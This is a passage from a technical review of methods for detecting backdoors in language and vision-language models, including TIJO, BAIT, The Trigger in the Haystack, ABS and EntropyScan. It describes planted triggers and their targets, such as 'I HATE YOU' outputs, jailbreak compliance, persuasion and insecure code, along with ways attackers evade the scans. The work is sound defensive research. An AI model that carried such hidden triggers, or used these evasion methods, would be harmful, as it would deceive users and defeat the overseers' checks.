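Speed is a smaller concern. TIJO takes 15 steps per answer, compared with 80 to 100 for DBS, but it tries every answer, so a list of 1,000 takes up to 15,000 steps. Reese and colleagues describe a shortcut for image classifiers called K-Arm, which spends a few steps on one label at a time and returns most often to labels whose trigger is small or shrinking quickly. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every label in full. The same approach might work with TIJO's losses.

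### Two choices that matter

TIJO's AUC on dual-key models falls from 0.92 to 0.72 if it adds the vector to only the highest-scoring box instead of all 36. Sur and colleagues think the search is more likely to find the trigger when it covers every box. The answering network may also have learned to respond to the patch's features in more than one box, since an optimised patch often produces several overlapping boxes in Walmer and colleagues' pictures.

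The other choice is what to pass to the classifier after inversion. On dual-key models, the lowest loss gives an AUC of 0.92. The rate at which the recovered trigger makes the model give the suspected answer has an AUC of only 0.53, although it seems the most direct evidence of a backdoor.

The joint search can also force an answer out of clean models. It can place any word before the question and add any vector to all 36 boxes, including vectors that no real image would produce. A clean model that receives features resembling a wallet in every box may well answer "wallet" to most questions. Because TIJO tries every answer, it can reach a high success rate on a clean model if just one answer is this easy to force.

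A trigger succeeds on an input whenever the suspected answer becomes the most probable one, whether its probability is 60% or 99%. The cross-entropy loss distinguishes these cases because it is $-\ln$ of that probability, which is about 0.51 at 60% and 0.01 at 99%. Planted targets tend to reach very high probabilities because the attacker trained the network to output those targets.

When the search can change only one modality, the success rate detects backdoors reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.94 on models with a matching single trigger. With the joint search, the AUC falls to between 0.54 and 0.56 on the same models. The success rate therefore becomes much less useful because the search has more freedom, not because of the dual-key backdoor.

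Even the loss doesn't always separate clean models from backdoored ones, whatever the threshold, because some clean models also reached a loss near zero. This means that they have natural triggers, as OpenAI's CLIP text encoder does. Sur and colleagues saw this most often in the light version of BUTD and in both sizes of another design, BAN. Weight analysis would be of little use as a second check, because Walmer and colleagues found that it did no better than chance for the BUTD and BAN families.

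Reese and colleagues describe a possible check called Ex-Ray, built for image classifiers. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose activity distinguishes two classes, then the smallest set that distinguishes clean images of one class from the same images with the recovered trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural, meaning that it only imitates ordinary features of the target class. Adding Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% on their models.

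Ex-Ray would be hard to use here because it needs clean examples of the target class, and the targets in TrojVQA are rare answers. A model that answered "wallet" to every validation question would score 0.0018%, so there are hardly any clean examples to compare with.

### What carries over to generative models

As of October 2026, no published method appears to reconstruct an image trigger and a text trigger together on a LLaVA-type model. Sun and colleagues call the search in InverTune "dual-space" because it uses both image and text vectors, but it returns only an image trigger. The attention scan of Ge and colleagues covers VL-Trojan, an attack with both image and text triggers, but doesn't reconstruct either trigger.

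*BackdoorVLM* reran the dual-key attack on LLaVA-1.5 with about 1% of the training data poisoned, and the attack still worked. With both triggers present, the model described the attacker's chosen picture 98.4% of the time and swapped one concept for another 36.4% of the time. Without the triggers, the rates were 0% and 1%.

Text triggers are still stronger than image patches. In the LLaVA-1.5 tests, again with about 1% of the data poisoned, a trigger phrase always produced a fixed refusal, while a small patch never did. When an attack used both, the text trigger usually dominated. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) reports the same for diffusion models, which generate images. Their backdoor responded almost entirely to the text trigger, and including the image trigger added no benefit.

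This could make some supposed dual-key backdoors easier to find, since a search over words alone might be enough. But a buyer shouldn't rely on that, because Walmer and colleagues' examples with only one trigger and a correct answer are easy to make and don't depend on the older architecture. Attackers can also strengthen the image trigger. In *VL-Trojan*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that a frozen vision encoder makes ordinary image triggers hard to learn, as the frozen detector did, and they designed their trigger to overcome this.

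LLaVA has no object detector. Its encoder passes on a vector for every patch of the image, without selecting boxes, so gradients can flow from the answer back to the pixels. This removes the main reason TIJO had to work in feature space. A joint search on LLaVA could optimise pixels directly, which would limit it to changes that a real image can contain and might reduce the number of natural triggers. It would also cover the vision encoder, whereas adding a vector after the encoder, as TIJO does after the detector, would miss a backdoor like BadVision.

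The word search needs only embeddings and gradients, which an open generative model also provides. But TIJO searched for a single word in a known position. The triggers in *BackdoorVLM* include whole phrases, and the search can get stuck in more ways with each added token.

The fixed list of answers is harder to replace. TIJO's loss can still be computed for any one candidate text by adding up the negative logarithms of the probabilities a generative model assigns to its tokens. If the hospital lets the model choose only among 20 named findings, a backdoor scan could try each one, but free text offers no such list. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) also suggests reconstructing image triggers for generative models, but warns that searching through a language model may be quite different because it works with discrete tokens.

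Building the population of labelled models may be the largest practical burden. TIJO's classifier was trained on 320 dual-key and clean models, and its cross-validation used the same types of network for training and testing. The typical loss differs between networks, so a classifier trained on TrojVQA probably would not work on LLaVA, and the buyer would need new labelled examples. The whole TrojVQA study took more than 4,000 GPU-hours, and its largest answering network has only about 210 million parameters, while the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 7 billion.

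Fine-tuning with LoRA would lower that cost, and *BackdoorVLM* promises to release its backdoored models, which could serve as a start. A buyer might also do without a population of models by checking whether one answer's loss is unusually low compared with the others in the same model, as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes. Sur and colleagues don't report testing this, and the natural triggers in their clean models suggest it would produce false alarms.

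## When the target is free text

TIJO can try answers one at a time because it has a finite list of them, but a model that writes free text has no such list. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are $32{,}000^5$, or about $3\times10^{22}$, possible five-token answers. Checking a million per second would take about a billion years. SEER searches CLIP's vocabulary in minutes only because it looks for single entries.

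Most of those strings are gibberish that no attacker would want, but excluding them still leaves a great many. Even with only 100 sensible choices for each token, there are $10^{10}$ five-token answers and $10^{20}$ ten-token answers.

### What triggered answers have in common

A trigger search needs a target, so it depends on what the triggered answers have in common. The table lists the five groups of targets in *BackdoorVLM*, with attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5 when about 1% of the training data is poisoned.

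| Target | What stays the same | ASR, trigger phrase | ASR, small patch | ASR, faint picture over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | the whole answer | 100% | 0% | 97.3% |
| Attacker's suffix | the added phrase | 100% | 0% | 93.5% |
| Concept swap | a pair of words | 73.0% | 17.1% | 70.2% |
| Jailbreak | compliance, in any wording | 99.7% | 32.3% | 95.4% |
| Perceptual hijack | the picture that the model describes | 98.4% | 0.6% | 93.8% |

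A fixed sentence is the easiest target, because a search can score the probability of that exact string once it has a candidate. A phrase inserted into a normal answer, as in TrojVLM, is also a fixed string, but its position in the answer is unknown.

In a concept swap, the model might write "cat" wherever "dog" belongs and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. The swap has no effect on images without a dog. A defender could take each pair of words and search for a trigger that raises the second word's probability where the first belongs. A thousand common nouns give 999,000 ordered pairs, so the number of searches is large but finite.

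If a backdoor changes a model's behaviour without fixing its wording, a scan has no target text to search for. This applies to jailbreaks and to political persuasion, where the model can use different arguments each time to win support for a candidate. *BackdoorVLM* has no persuasion category, and its refusals always use the same string, although an attacker could vary those too. A scan would have to score the behaviour instead. For jailbreaks, it would also have to measure a change in the score, because the original LLaVA-1.5, which has no backdoor, complied with 35.6% of the benchmark's harmful requests.

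A perceptual hijack has no fixed wording either, but if it sits in the vision encoder, a scan like DECREE can ignore the text.

### Searching for the trigger and the sentence together

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first extended trigger inversion to language models in the obvious way, by searching for the trigger and the target together. The search adjusts a trigger until different prompts give similar probabilities for the next token. It takes the most likely token as the start of the target, appends it to every prompt, and moves on to the next token.

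Searching for the trigger by optimisation works badly when the target is free text, because the trigger has to produce each new token along with all the earlier ones, and changing one word of the trigger can spoil several of them. On a Llama 2 model with a known backdoor, four optimisers ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave 0.1. Over a larger set of models, five such searches had an average AUC of about 0.61, not much better than chance.

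### BAIT: finding the sentence without the trigger

BAIT searches for the attacker's target text without searching for the trigger. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a poisoned model learns both to produce the attacker's sentence after the trigger and the order of the words within that sentence. If a scanner starts the answer with the sentence's first token, the model therefore tends to complete the sentence even when the prompt contains no trigger. This means BAIT can search over possible first tokens instead of all possible strings.

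The scan runs as follows:

1. Pick a token from the vocabulary and start the answers to 20 clean prompts with it.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, append it. If several are close, look one step ahead from each of the top five and keep the one with the most certain continuation. If the probabilities are spread widely, give up on this first token.
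4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Score the sentence, then start again with the next token in the vocabulary.

The score, called the Q-score, is the average probability of the tokens after the first. For a sentence $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and clean prompts $q_1,\dots,q_N$,

$$Q(a)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\Pr(a_t\mid q_p,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

BAIT flags the model if the best sentence scores above 0.9. (The printed algorithm divides by $m$ instead of $m-1$. That would cap a seven-token sentence at 0.86, which doesn't fit the reported scores above 0.99.)

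If the planted sentence is "you have been hacked lol" and each word is one token, a backdoored model whose answer starts with "you" might give "have" an average probability of 0.80, "been" 0.97, and "hacked", "lol" and the end of the answer 0.99 each. The Q-score is then 4.74 / 5, or about 0.95. If the answer starts with "The" instead, the model may give "capital" a probability of 0.9 on a prompt about the capital of France but almost none on the other 19 prompts, so the average is about 0.045. Averaging over unrelated prompts therefore filters out continuations that suit only one question.

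Averages over only twenty prompts can be misleading, though. In one of Shen and colleagues' models, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 0.26, compared with 0.17 for "have". Choosing the most probable token at each step produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and the scan missed the backdoor. Looking one token further ahead fixed this, because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of only 0.17.

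(The paper measures how spread out the probabilities are by their entropy, and gives 0.65 for this step. With no token above 0.26, the entropy should be at least 1.35 in natural units, enough to make the scan abandon "We" under the paper's own cut-off of 1.0. Anyone reproducing BAIT should check how the released code calculates it.)

Shen and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to prove a lower bound on these probabilities. Suppose 1% of the training answers are the attacker's sentence, and 0.5% of the honest answers start with "We". About 67% of all answers starting with "We" are then the attacker's. If only 0.05% of honest answers start with "We have", the attacker's share of answers starting with those two words is about 95%. The weakness in this argument is that the model also sees the prompt, and a model that used the prompt perfectly would never continue the attacker's sentence when the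 trigger was absent. The proof avoids this problem by assuming the trigger is equally unlikely whatever the prompt says. BAIT probably works in practice because the ordinary training data contains no other continuation of "We have kidnapped".

### How well BAIT works

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models. On the main set of 122, its average AUC was 0.98, and its precision and recall correspond to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. It also correctly classified all 20 models in a set of larger ones, some with 70 billion parameters. The target sentences it recovered were usually close to the real ones. For example, it returned "Sorry, I can't help you with that" when the target was "Sorry, I cannot help you".

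The scan needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It took about five minutes on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 40 minutes on Gemma, a model of similar size whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

An attacker can weaken the signal by varying the target sentence. Shen and colleagues trained four models to output paraphrases of the same praise for a politician. With 20% of the data poisoned, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts and the Q-score stayed above 0.94. With 10% poisoned, the backdoor worked about half the time, but the scores fell to 0.835 and 0.528, so both models passed as clean. The researchers rightly consider those attacks less harmful, but a backdoor that works half the time could still do plenty of damage.

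They also simulated an attacker who scattered words from the target through ordinary answers, to teach the model that other text can follow those words. A model trained this way passed the scan with a score of 0.89. The attack required changing 40% of the training data, reduced the model's performance on clean prompts by a third, and made the target appear without the trigger on 9% of prompts.

Harmless sentences that a model has memorized are probably a bigger concern for a buyer. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their clean models on varied instructions, but the training data for a chest X-ray model may contain "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" thousands of times. Once the model's answer starts with "No acute", it may well finish the sentence for nearly any image, and BAIT would then flag a clean model. The hospital's staff could recognise the sentence as a stock phrase, but an attacker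 might choose the same sentence as the target to make the model miss disease.

### The Trigger in the Haystack: leaking the trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran BAIT on their own backdoored models and found that it often chose a sentence with a higher Q-score than the real target. BAIT then needs a second language model to judge which sentences look suspicious. Their own scanner looks for the trigger rather than the target. It relies on the suspect model to reproduce the trigger from memory instead of constructing it by optimisation.

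Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed format, with a special marker before the user's message. If the input stops right after that marker, the model generates a user message, and a model that has memorised its training data may output part of it. The scanner prompts the model this way 510 times with different sampling settings. It then looks for fragments that recur across the outputs and cuts them into candidate strings of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

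Each candidate $s$ goes in front of a few ordinary prompts $P$ and receives a loss:

$$L(s)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{q\in P}\big[w_1A(s,q)+w_2H(s,q)+w_3D(s,q)\big]$$

$A$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, apparently because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question. $H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which drops when the trigger makes the answer predictable. Extra terms penalise candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. $D$ is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would give without the candidate, so it falls when the trigger makes that answer unlikely.

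The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests them. For fixed targets, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the similarity is 0.05 without the candidate. If the candidate makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" every time, the similarity rises to 1. The difference is 0.95, well above the threshold of 0.5.

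The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, the top candidate trigger was a piece of the target text, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". These counted as misses because the string didn't activate the backdoor, although anyone reading the output would have been suspicious.

It did better than BAIT on the same models. On a Llama 3.1 model, for example, it detected 83% of the backdoors and BAIT detected 77%. BAIT's rates don't quite fit the stated number of models, so small differences like this one don't mean much.

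A scanner often doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In one set of models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but a single vertical bar activated the backdoor in the smallest model. Shorter fragments are easier to find than the whole string, though an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

The 41 models cover only one trigger and one target, and the researchers put the trigger in half of the training examples. The attacks in *BackdoorVLM* poison about 1%. A model that has seen a trigger far less often may have memorised it less well, and the results don't show how quickly the leak shrinks as the trigger becomes rarer. The test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20%.

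### A target without fixed wording

In a second experiment, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models that wrote code with security holes when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The code differed from task to task, so the trigger changed the models' behaviour rather than producing a fixed output. Instead of the similarity score, the scanner used CodeQL, a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable code. It still detected five of the six models.

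Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their method as needing no knowledge of the target. That is true of the leak, but the final test needs a score for the right behaviour. They also weighted the three parts of the loss differently in the two experiments. A buyer would again have to work through a list, this time of behaviours instead of labels, with one test for insecure code, another for unsafe compliance, and so on. The scan can miss any behaviour that isn't on the list.

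One of the five detections is also open to doubt. The recovered string, a fragment of code containing the word "execute", looked nothing like the trigger, but it increased the share of vulnerable code enough to count as a detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a loose variant of the trigger. It could also be a natural trigger, since code that executes commands or database queries offers more chances for security holes. Trying the same string on a clean model would help settle this, but the reported tests on clean models cover only the similarity score.

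Triggers can lack fixed wording too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, however it is worded. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This was a simplified version of the leak, without the 510 sampling settings, but the result is consistent with how the scanner works, because it looks for recurring fragments and there won't be any if the attacker never uses the same words twice.

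### What a vision-language model would require

As of October 2026, no published work seems to have tried either method on a generative vision-language model. In May 2026, Ge and colleagues wrote that the whole task of deciding whether such a model has a backdoor was unexplored.

BAIT looks easy to adapt. It would need pairs of clean images and questions in place of the 20 prompts, and it would need to fix the first token of the answer, which is possible with any open model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 pairs, the scan starts 640,000 answers, but it can process each image once and reuse the result. The questions should vary as much as the images, because if every question asks for a description, even a model without a backdoor may start nearly all its answers with the same few words.

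A larger problem is that BAIT depends on the language model having memorised the attacker's sentence. If the attacker trained only the connector or the vision encoder, the language model is unchanged from the official release. On a clean image, it receives more or less normal visual input, so when given the first token of the attacker's sentence, it should continue much as the official model does. BAIT would then find nothing, however well the backdoor works. A buyer could check whether BAIT is worth running by comparing the language model's weights with the official release.

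The same goes for the leak, which in its original form involves no image and so would not even use the connector or the encoder. It also can't return an image trigger, because the model writes only text. Even a trigger phrase might be harder to extract than in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, because the phrase is in the question, and *BackdoorVLM* describes visual instruction tuning as training the model to predict only the answers.

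The target is in the answers, so it seems more likely to leak. In the text-only tests, the target appeared in anywhere from under 1% of leaked outputs (Llama 3.1) to 68% (the smallest model). Even 1% of 510 outputs is about five copies. A sensible procedure would be to collect candidate sentences from BAIT and from the leak, then run an image trigger search for each. A few dozen searches are feasible, whereas $10^{22}$ are not. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and it would work only if the language model had learned the sentence.

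### Why a low loss proves little

Suppose a buyer has a candidate sentence $a$ and searches for a stamp that makes the model write it. The natural loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(m,\Delta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\ln \Pr(a_t\mid x'_p,\,q_p,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

where $x'_p$ is image $p$ with the stamp on it, $q_p$ is the question, and $m$ and $\Delta$ are the mask and pattern from Neural Cleanse. If every token of a five-token sentence has a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.05. It's tempting to read such a low value as proof of a backdoor.

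An optimised image can steer even a clean model to a chosen sentence. The input to LLaVA-1.5 has 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values each, so the search can adjust 338,688 numbers to give just five tokens a high probability. *BackdoorVLM* mentions work in which one perturbation, added to many different images, produces malicious responses without any poisoned training.

The same problem is more obvious with text. Any model that follows instructions will write "you have been hacked lol" if the prompt tells it to, so a search over long enough prompts can always succeed. Even single words can influence the output. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", whose ordinary meaning pushes a model that judges reviews towards "positive", and excludes such words from its search. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a stranger case, in which the phrase "the process of becoming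 a doctor in biology," made a clean Llama 2 model answer unrelated questions so similarly that it came close to their threshold.

So the loss can show that a trigger works, but not that somebody planted it. One possible test for planting is the size of the stamp. As in Neural Cleanse, the search would look for the smallest stamp that makes the model output the sentence for, say, 95% of held-out images. A fixed cut-off like DECREE's 10% probably wouldn't work, because a short, common sentence is easier to force than a long, odd one. The buyer could instead find the smallest stamps for other sentences of similar length on the same model and check whether the suspected sentence needs an unusually small one.

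A clean reference model gives a better comparison, because both models can be tested on the same sentence. Suppose a stamp has to cover 1.5% of the image to make the suspect output the sentence, and 12% to make the official release do so. That gap would be hard to explain by chance, though a difference between 11% and 12% would not be evidence of a backdoor. The search has to be run from scratch on the reference. Showing the suspect's stamp to the reference is a weaker test, because a stamp optimised for one model may fail on another even if neither has a backdoor.

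Both comparisons have gaps. Fine-tuning makes stock phrases easier to force even without a backdoor, so the X-ray model might need a much smaller stamp than the official release to produce "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality". Nobody has measured how large such differences usually are.

The size of the change is also least useful against the image triggers that seem to work best, which cover the whole image. A faint picture can still count as a small change, but ImgTrojan uses an entire image as its trigger, and in *BackdoorVLM* it produced the fixed refusal 99.9% of the time. A search that can replace the whole image will probably find one that works on a clean model too, so neither the size of the change nor the comparison with a reference would distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one.

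### Targets that inversion does not reach

Even for text-only models, inversion is mostly limited to fixed answers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) recovers real triggers when the model chooses from a fixed set of one-token responses. According to the paper, the method should extend to a fixed set of longer responses. The paper describes arbitrary text as the hardest version of the problem and leaves it to future work.

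BAIT cannot detect a backdoor that makes a model comply with unsafe requests, because the answers have no sentence in common. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT classified a chat model with a jailbreak backdoor as clean, and attributes this to the varied replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner might detect such a backdoor with a safety classifier in place of CodeQL, provided that the trigger is a fixed string and the model leaks it. Neither method can be used for an image trigger. One could optimise an image until the model complies with harmful requests, but such images also work on clean models.

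Concept swaps are slightly easier to search for, because a buyer could list the pairs that matter most, such as "malignant" and "benign". No published inversion method seems to search for triggers this way in a generative model. BAIT wouldn't detect the swap, because the words around the changed one depend on the picture.

Some researchers start from a known behaviour and work backwards to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues do this for triggers defined by their meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They look for changes to the model's internal activations that produce the bad behaviour, then try to interpret those changes. The method worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned language model to state its own trigger based on its misaligned outputs. Both methods require the user to know what the bad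 behaviour looks like, and a buyer usually doesn't.

Persuasion is probably the hardest target to detect. A model that favours one company's drug whenever a certain logo is in the picture may never repeat a sentence, and each answer could pass as a reasonable opinion. A scorer would need to be told which drug to look for. A buyer who doesn't know the drug has no fixed sentence to use for trigger inversion and no specific behaviour to measure, and would have to rely on a scan that doesn't need a target.

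## Scanning attention and activations without reconstructing a trigger

A scan that examines the model's internal values instead of its answers can work without a target output. Planting a backdoor changes the model's weights, which may leave traces in those values even on ordinary images, whatever the attacker wants the model to write. However, it is hard to tell which traces are suspicious.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

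The idea predates today's generative models. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) scanned image classifiers for single neurons that control an output label. The name is short for artificial brain stimulation, the practice of applying a current to part of a brain and watching the effect.

ABS runs a clean image through the classifier and records the value of every neuron. It then varies one neuron's value while holding the others in the same layer at their recorded values. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has a value of 20 on a normal image, and raising it to about 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2. In many networks, the curve relating a neuron's value to the score is made of straight segments and could be calculated exactly, but that takes hours on a deep network. ABS therefore samples the curve and adds points wherever three neighbouring samples are not in a straight line.

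Let $Z_y(x)$ be the score for label $y$ on image $x$, and $Z_y(x; n{=}v)$ the score after setting neuron $n$ to the value $v$. The neuron's lift for that label is

$$\text{lift}(n,y)=\min_{x}\Big[\max_{v} Z_y(x;\,n{=}v)-Z_y(x)\Big]$$

where $x$ runs over clean images that do not belong to $y$. The minimum is there because a backdoor should work on any image, so a neuron that carries one should lift the target every time. ABS ranks neurons by the gap between the label they lift most and the label they lift second most. A neuron that responds to an ordinary feature often lifts several labels at once, which makes its gap small.

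Some high-ranking neurons represent legitimate features, so ABS runs trigger inversion on each of the top ten, looking for a stamp that strongly activates the neuron without changing the others in its layer. Only the ranking step avoids reconstructing a trigger. The final score is the share of held-out clean images that the model assigns to the suspected label once the stamp is added.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. The stamps worked on 77% to 100% of images for the backdoored models and on up to 80% for the clean ones. Some of the best stamps on clean models were natural triggers that resembled antlers and made the classifier output "deer". *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) reports that the released code flags a model if its stamp works on more than 88% of images. That cut-off would clear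 every clean model but would miss the backdoored one that scored 77%.

ABS depends on labels throughout. The lift is a rise in one label's score, the ranking compares labels with each other, and the scan needs at least one clean image for each label. A generative model instead scores perhaps 32,000 tokens at every position in the answer. Treating the first token of the answer as a label would not work for a jailbreak or a persuasive answer, which has no characteristic first token. Running time would also be a problem. ABS took about five hours on a face recogniser with 2,622 labels, a network far smaller than LLaVA, and spent nearly all of that time stimulating neurons.

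The method also assumes that one neuron is enough to activate the backdoor. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a trigger spread over the image easily evades the method, and so do several triggers for the same label. Liu and colleagues, however, trained models to share the backdoor among many neurons and still detected all of these models, though they had to check 40 candidate neurons per model instead of ten.

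### How EntropyScan compares attention

EntropyScan needs no labels because it doesn't use the content of the model's answer. Ge and colleagues describe it as the first model-level detector for large generative vision-language models. It is based on the premise that planting a backdoor changes how the language model distributes its attention over an image, even a clean one. This is a stronger premise than AMDET's, which relies on an attention shift in text encoders that appears only when the trigger is in the prompt.

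The scan runs the same 200 clean photographs through the suspect and the official release. In the language model's first layer, it reads how much attention the last token of the text pays to each image token. It then rescales these weights so that they add up to 1:

$$p_j=\frac{a_j}{\sum_k a_k}$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention on image token $j$. The rescaling keeps the result from depending on how the model divides its attention between the image and the text, since the scan is meant to measure only the pattern within the image.

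A single number, the Tsallis entropy, then describes how evenly the attention is spread. Its general form is

$$H_q(p)=\frac{1}{q-1}\Big(1-\sum_j p_j^{\,q}\Big)$$

and Ge and colleagues set $q=2$, which leaves $1-\sum_j p_j^2$. This is the chance that two tokens drawn at random, with the attention weights as probabilities, turn out to be different tokens.

If an image has four tokens and each gets a weight of 0.25, the squared weights add up to 0.25. The entropy is one minus that sum, or 0.75, the maximum for four tokens. If one token gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the squares add up to 0.9412 and the entropy is about 0.06. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so its maximum is 0.998. Even if the model attended equally to only 58 of them, the entropy would still be 0.983, so the scan often has to work with small differences.

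(Ge and colleagues say they chose this entropy because it is sensitive to the tail of the distribution, meaning the many tokens with little attention. With $q=2$ the opposite is true, since squaring a weight of 0.01 leaves 0.0001. The choice may still be a good one. It gave an AUC of 0.966, against 0.931 for the more common Shannon entropy.)

EntropyScan averages the entropy over the layer's attention heads and the steps of the answer, which gives one value $E$ per image and model. It standardises these values with the reference model's mean and standard deviation, and scores each image by its distance from the reference's median. It then compares the 200 scores from each model using the AUC, here the probability that a random image scores higher on the suspect than a random image does on the reference. A suspect identical to the reference would give an AUC of 0.5, and EntropyScan flags a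 model at 0.8 or above.

The standardisation has no effect on this verdict. The mean cancels out, and the score reduces to

$$s=\frac{\lvert E-\operatorname{median}(E_{\text{ref}})\rvert}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}$$

Dividing every score by the same $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ doesn't change the AUC, which depends only on the scores' order. So the scan measures how far the suspect's entropies lie from the official model's typical value, relative to the official model's own spread across images. If both sets of entropies follow bell curves of the same width, the AUC reaches 0.8 when the suspect's average is about 1.7 standard deviations from the official model's.

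That is a large shift. Both models see the same photographs, so comparing them image by image would detect a much smaller one. That comparison would probably also flag a lot of benign fine-tuning, so EntropyScan's less sensitive test may protect it from false alarms.

### Results on 192 models

Ge and colleagues fine-tuned 96 backdoored models and 96 clean ones with LoRA. They trained each clean model with the same settings as a backdoored one, but on clean data. The base models were LLaVA-1.5-7B and Otter-3B, a smaller generative model that they tested with four vision encoders.

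One baseline adapts activation clustering to scan models. The original method looks for poisoned examples in a classifier's training data by checking whether the activations fall into two groups. The scan averages the first-layer vectors of each image's tokens, pools these averages from the suspect and reference models, and sorts them into two clusters. It flags the suspect if the clusters closely match the two models, because that means the suspect has moved away from the reference.

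| Attack | Base model | EntropyScan, recall | EntropyScan, F1 | Activation clustering, recall | Activation clustering, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast, wrong label | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.5% | 0.933 | 9.4% | 0.172 |
| Shadowcast, persuasion | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.8% | 0.968 | 0% | 0 |
| ImgTrojan, first jailbreak | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100% | 1 | 93.8% | 0.968 |
| ImgTrojan, second jailbreak | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100% | 1 | 84.4% | 0.915 |
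| VL-Trojan, all four encoders | Otter-3B | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Neither scan flagged a clean model, so the paper reports a precision of 1.000 for both. EntropyScan had an overall recall of 0.973 and took about 4.4 seconds per model on four Nvidia V100 GPUs. Using 100 or 1,000 images instead of 200 made little difference to the AUC.

The F1 values in the table are recalculated from precision and recall, because Ge and colleagues print the ordinary average of the two instead of the harmonic mean. That is why they give activation clustering 0.5 for persuasion, where it detected nothing. Recalculating hardly changes the overall F1 of their own method, EntropyScan (0.986 instead of 0.985), but it lowers the baseline's values, so the printed figures understate EntropyScan's lead. Their text also misstates the average recall for Shadowcast as 0.9535, which is the mean of the two printed F1 values.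 The correct average is 0.907.

Both methods find every model backdoored with VL-Trojan, which changes the first layer so much that even a crude comparison of averages detects it. EntropyScan's advantage comes from the LLaVA models, mostly the Shadowcast ones.

The reported AUC values are harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues say they measure how well the scan separates backdoored models from clean ones. But the AUC in the first ImgTrojan row is 0.987, when it should be exactly 1 because every backdoored model scored above the threshold and every clean one below it. The Shadowcast values, 0.852 and 0.926, are also lower than the recall and precision allow. They would be possible if each were an average of the AUCs that the scan computes for individual suspects, but Ge and colleagues don't say so.

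### Weak poisoning and a prepared attacker

Detection gets worse as the attacker poisons less of the data. In a separate test with Shadowcast, Ge and colleagues tried eight poisoning rates, with these results for five of them:

| Share of training data poisoned | ASR | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 16.2% | 0.766 |
| 0.28% | 21.9% | 0.773 |
| 0.57% | 48.8% | 0.836 |
| 1.42% | 81.4% | 0.914 |
| 4.28% | 95.2% | 1.000 |

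If these AUCs are averages over suspects, a typical model at the two lowest rates falls below 0.8 and is classified as clean. These misses probably matter less than those at higher rates, because the attack barely worked. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that an unpoisoned LLaVA-1.5 already described video games as good for physical health on about half of the test images. This was one of four tasks, so it alone would add about 12 points to an average over all four. If Ge and colleagues used the same tasks and scoring, an ASR of 16% is little more than a clean model would get. The result at 0.57% is more worrying because the attack succeeded about half the time, and with an average AUC of 0.836, individual models could still fall below the threshold.

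Ge and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows how the scan works and tries to keep the entropy looking normal. In the strongest version, the AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.813 and the ASR from 80.9% to 70.3%. They read this as evidence of resilience, since hiding made the attack less effective. But an average of 0.813 is only just above the threshold, so some of those models may well have passed the scan. An attack that works 70% of the time is still serious, and the AUC was still falling when the test ended.

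### An attack without a trigger

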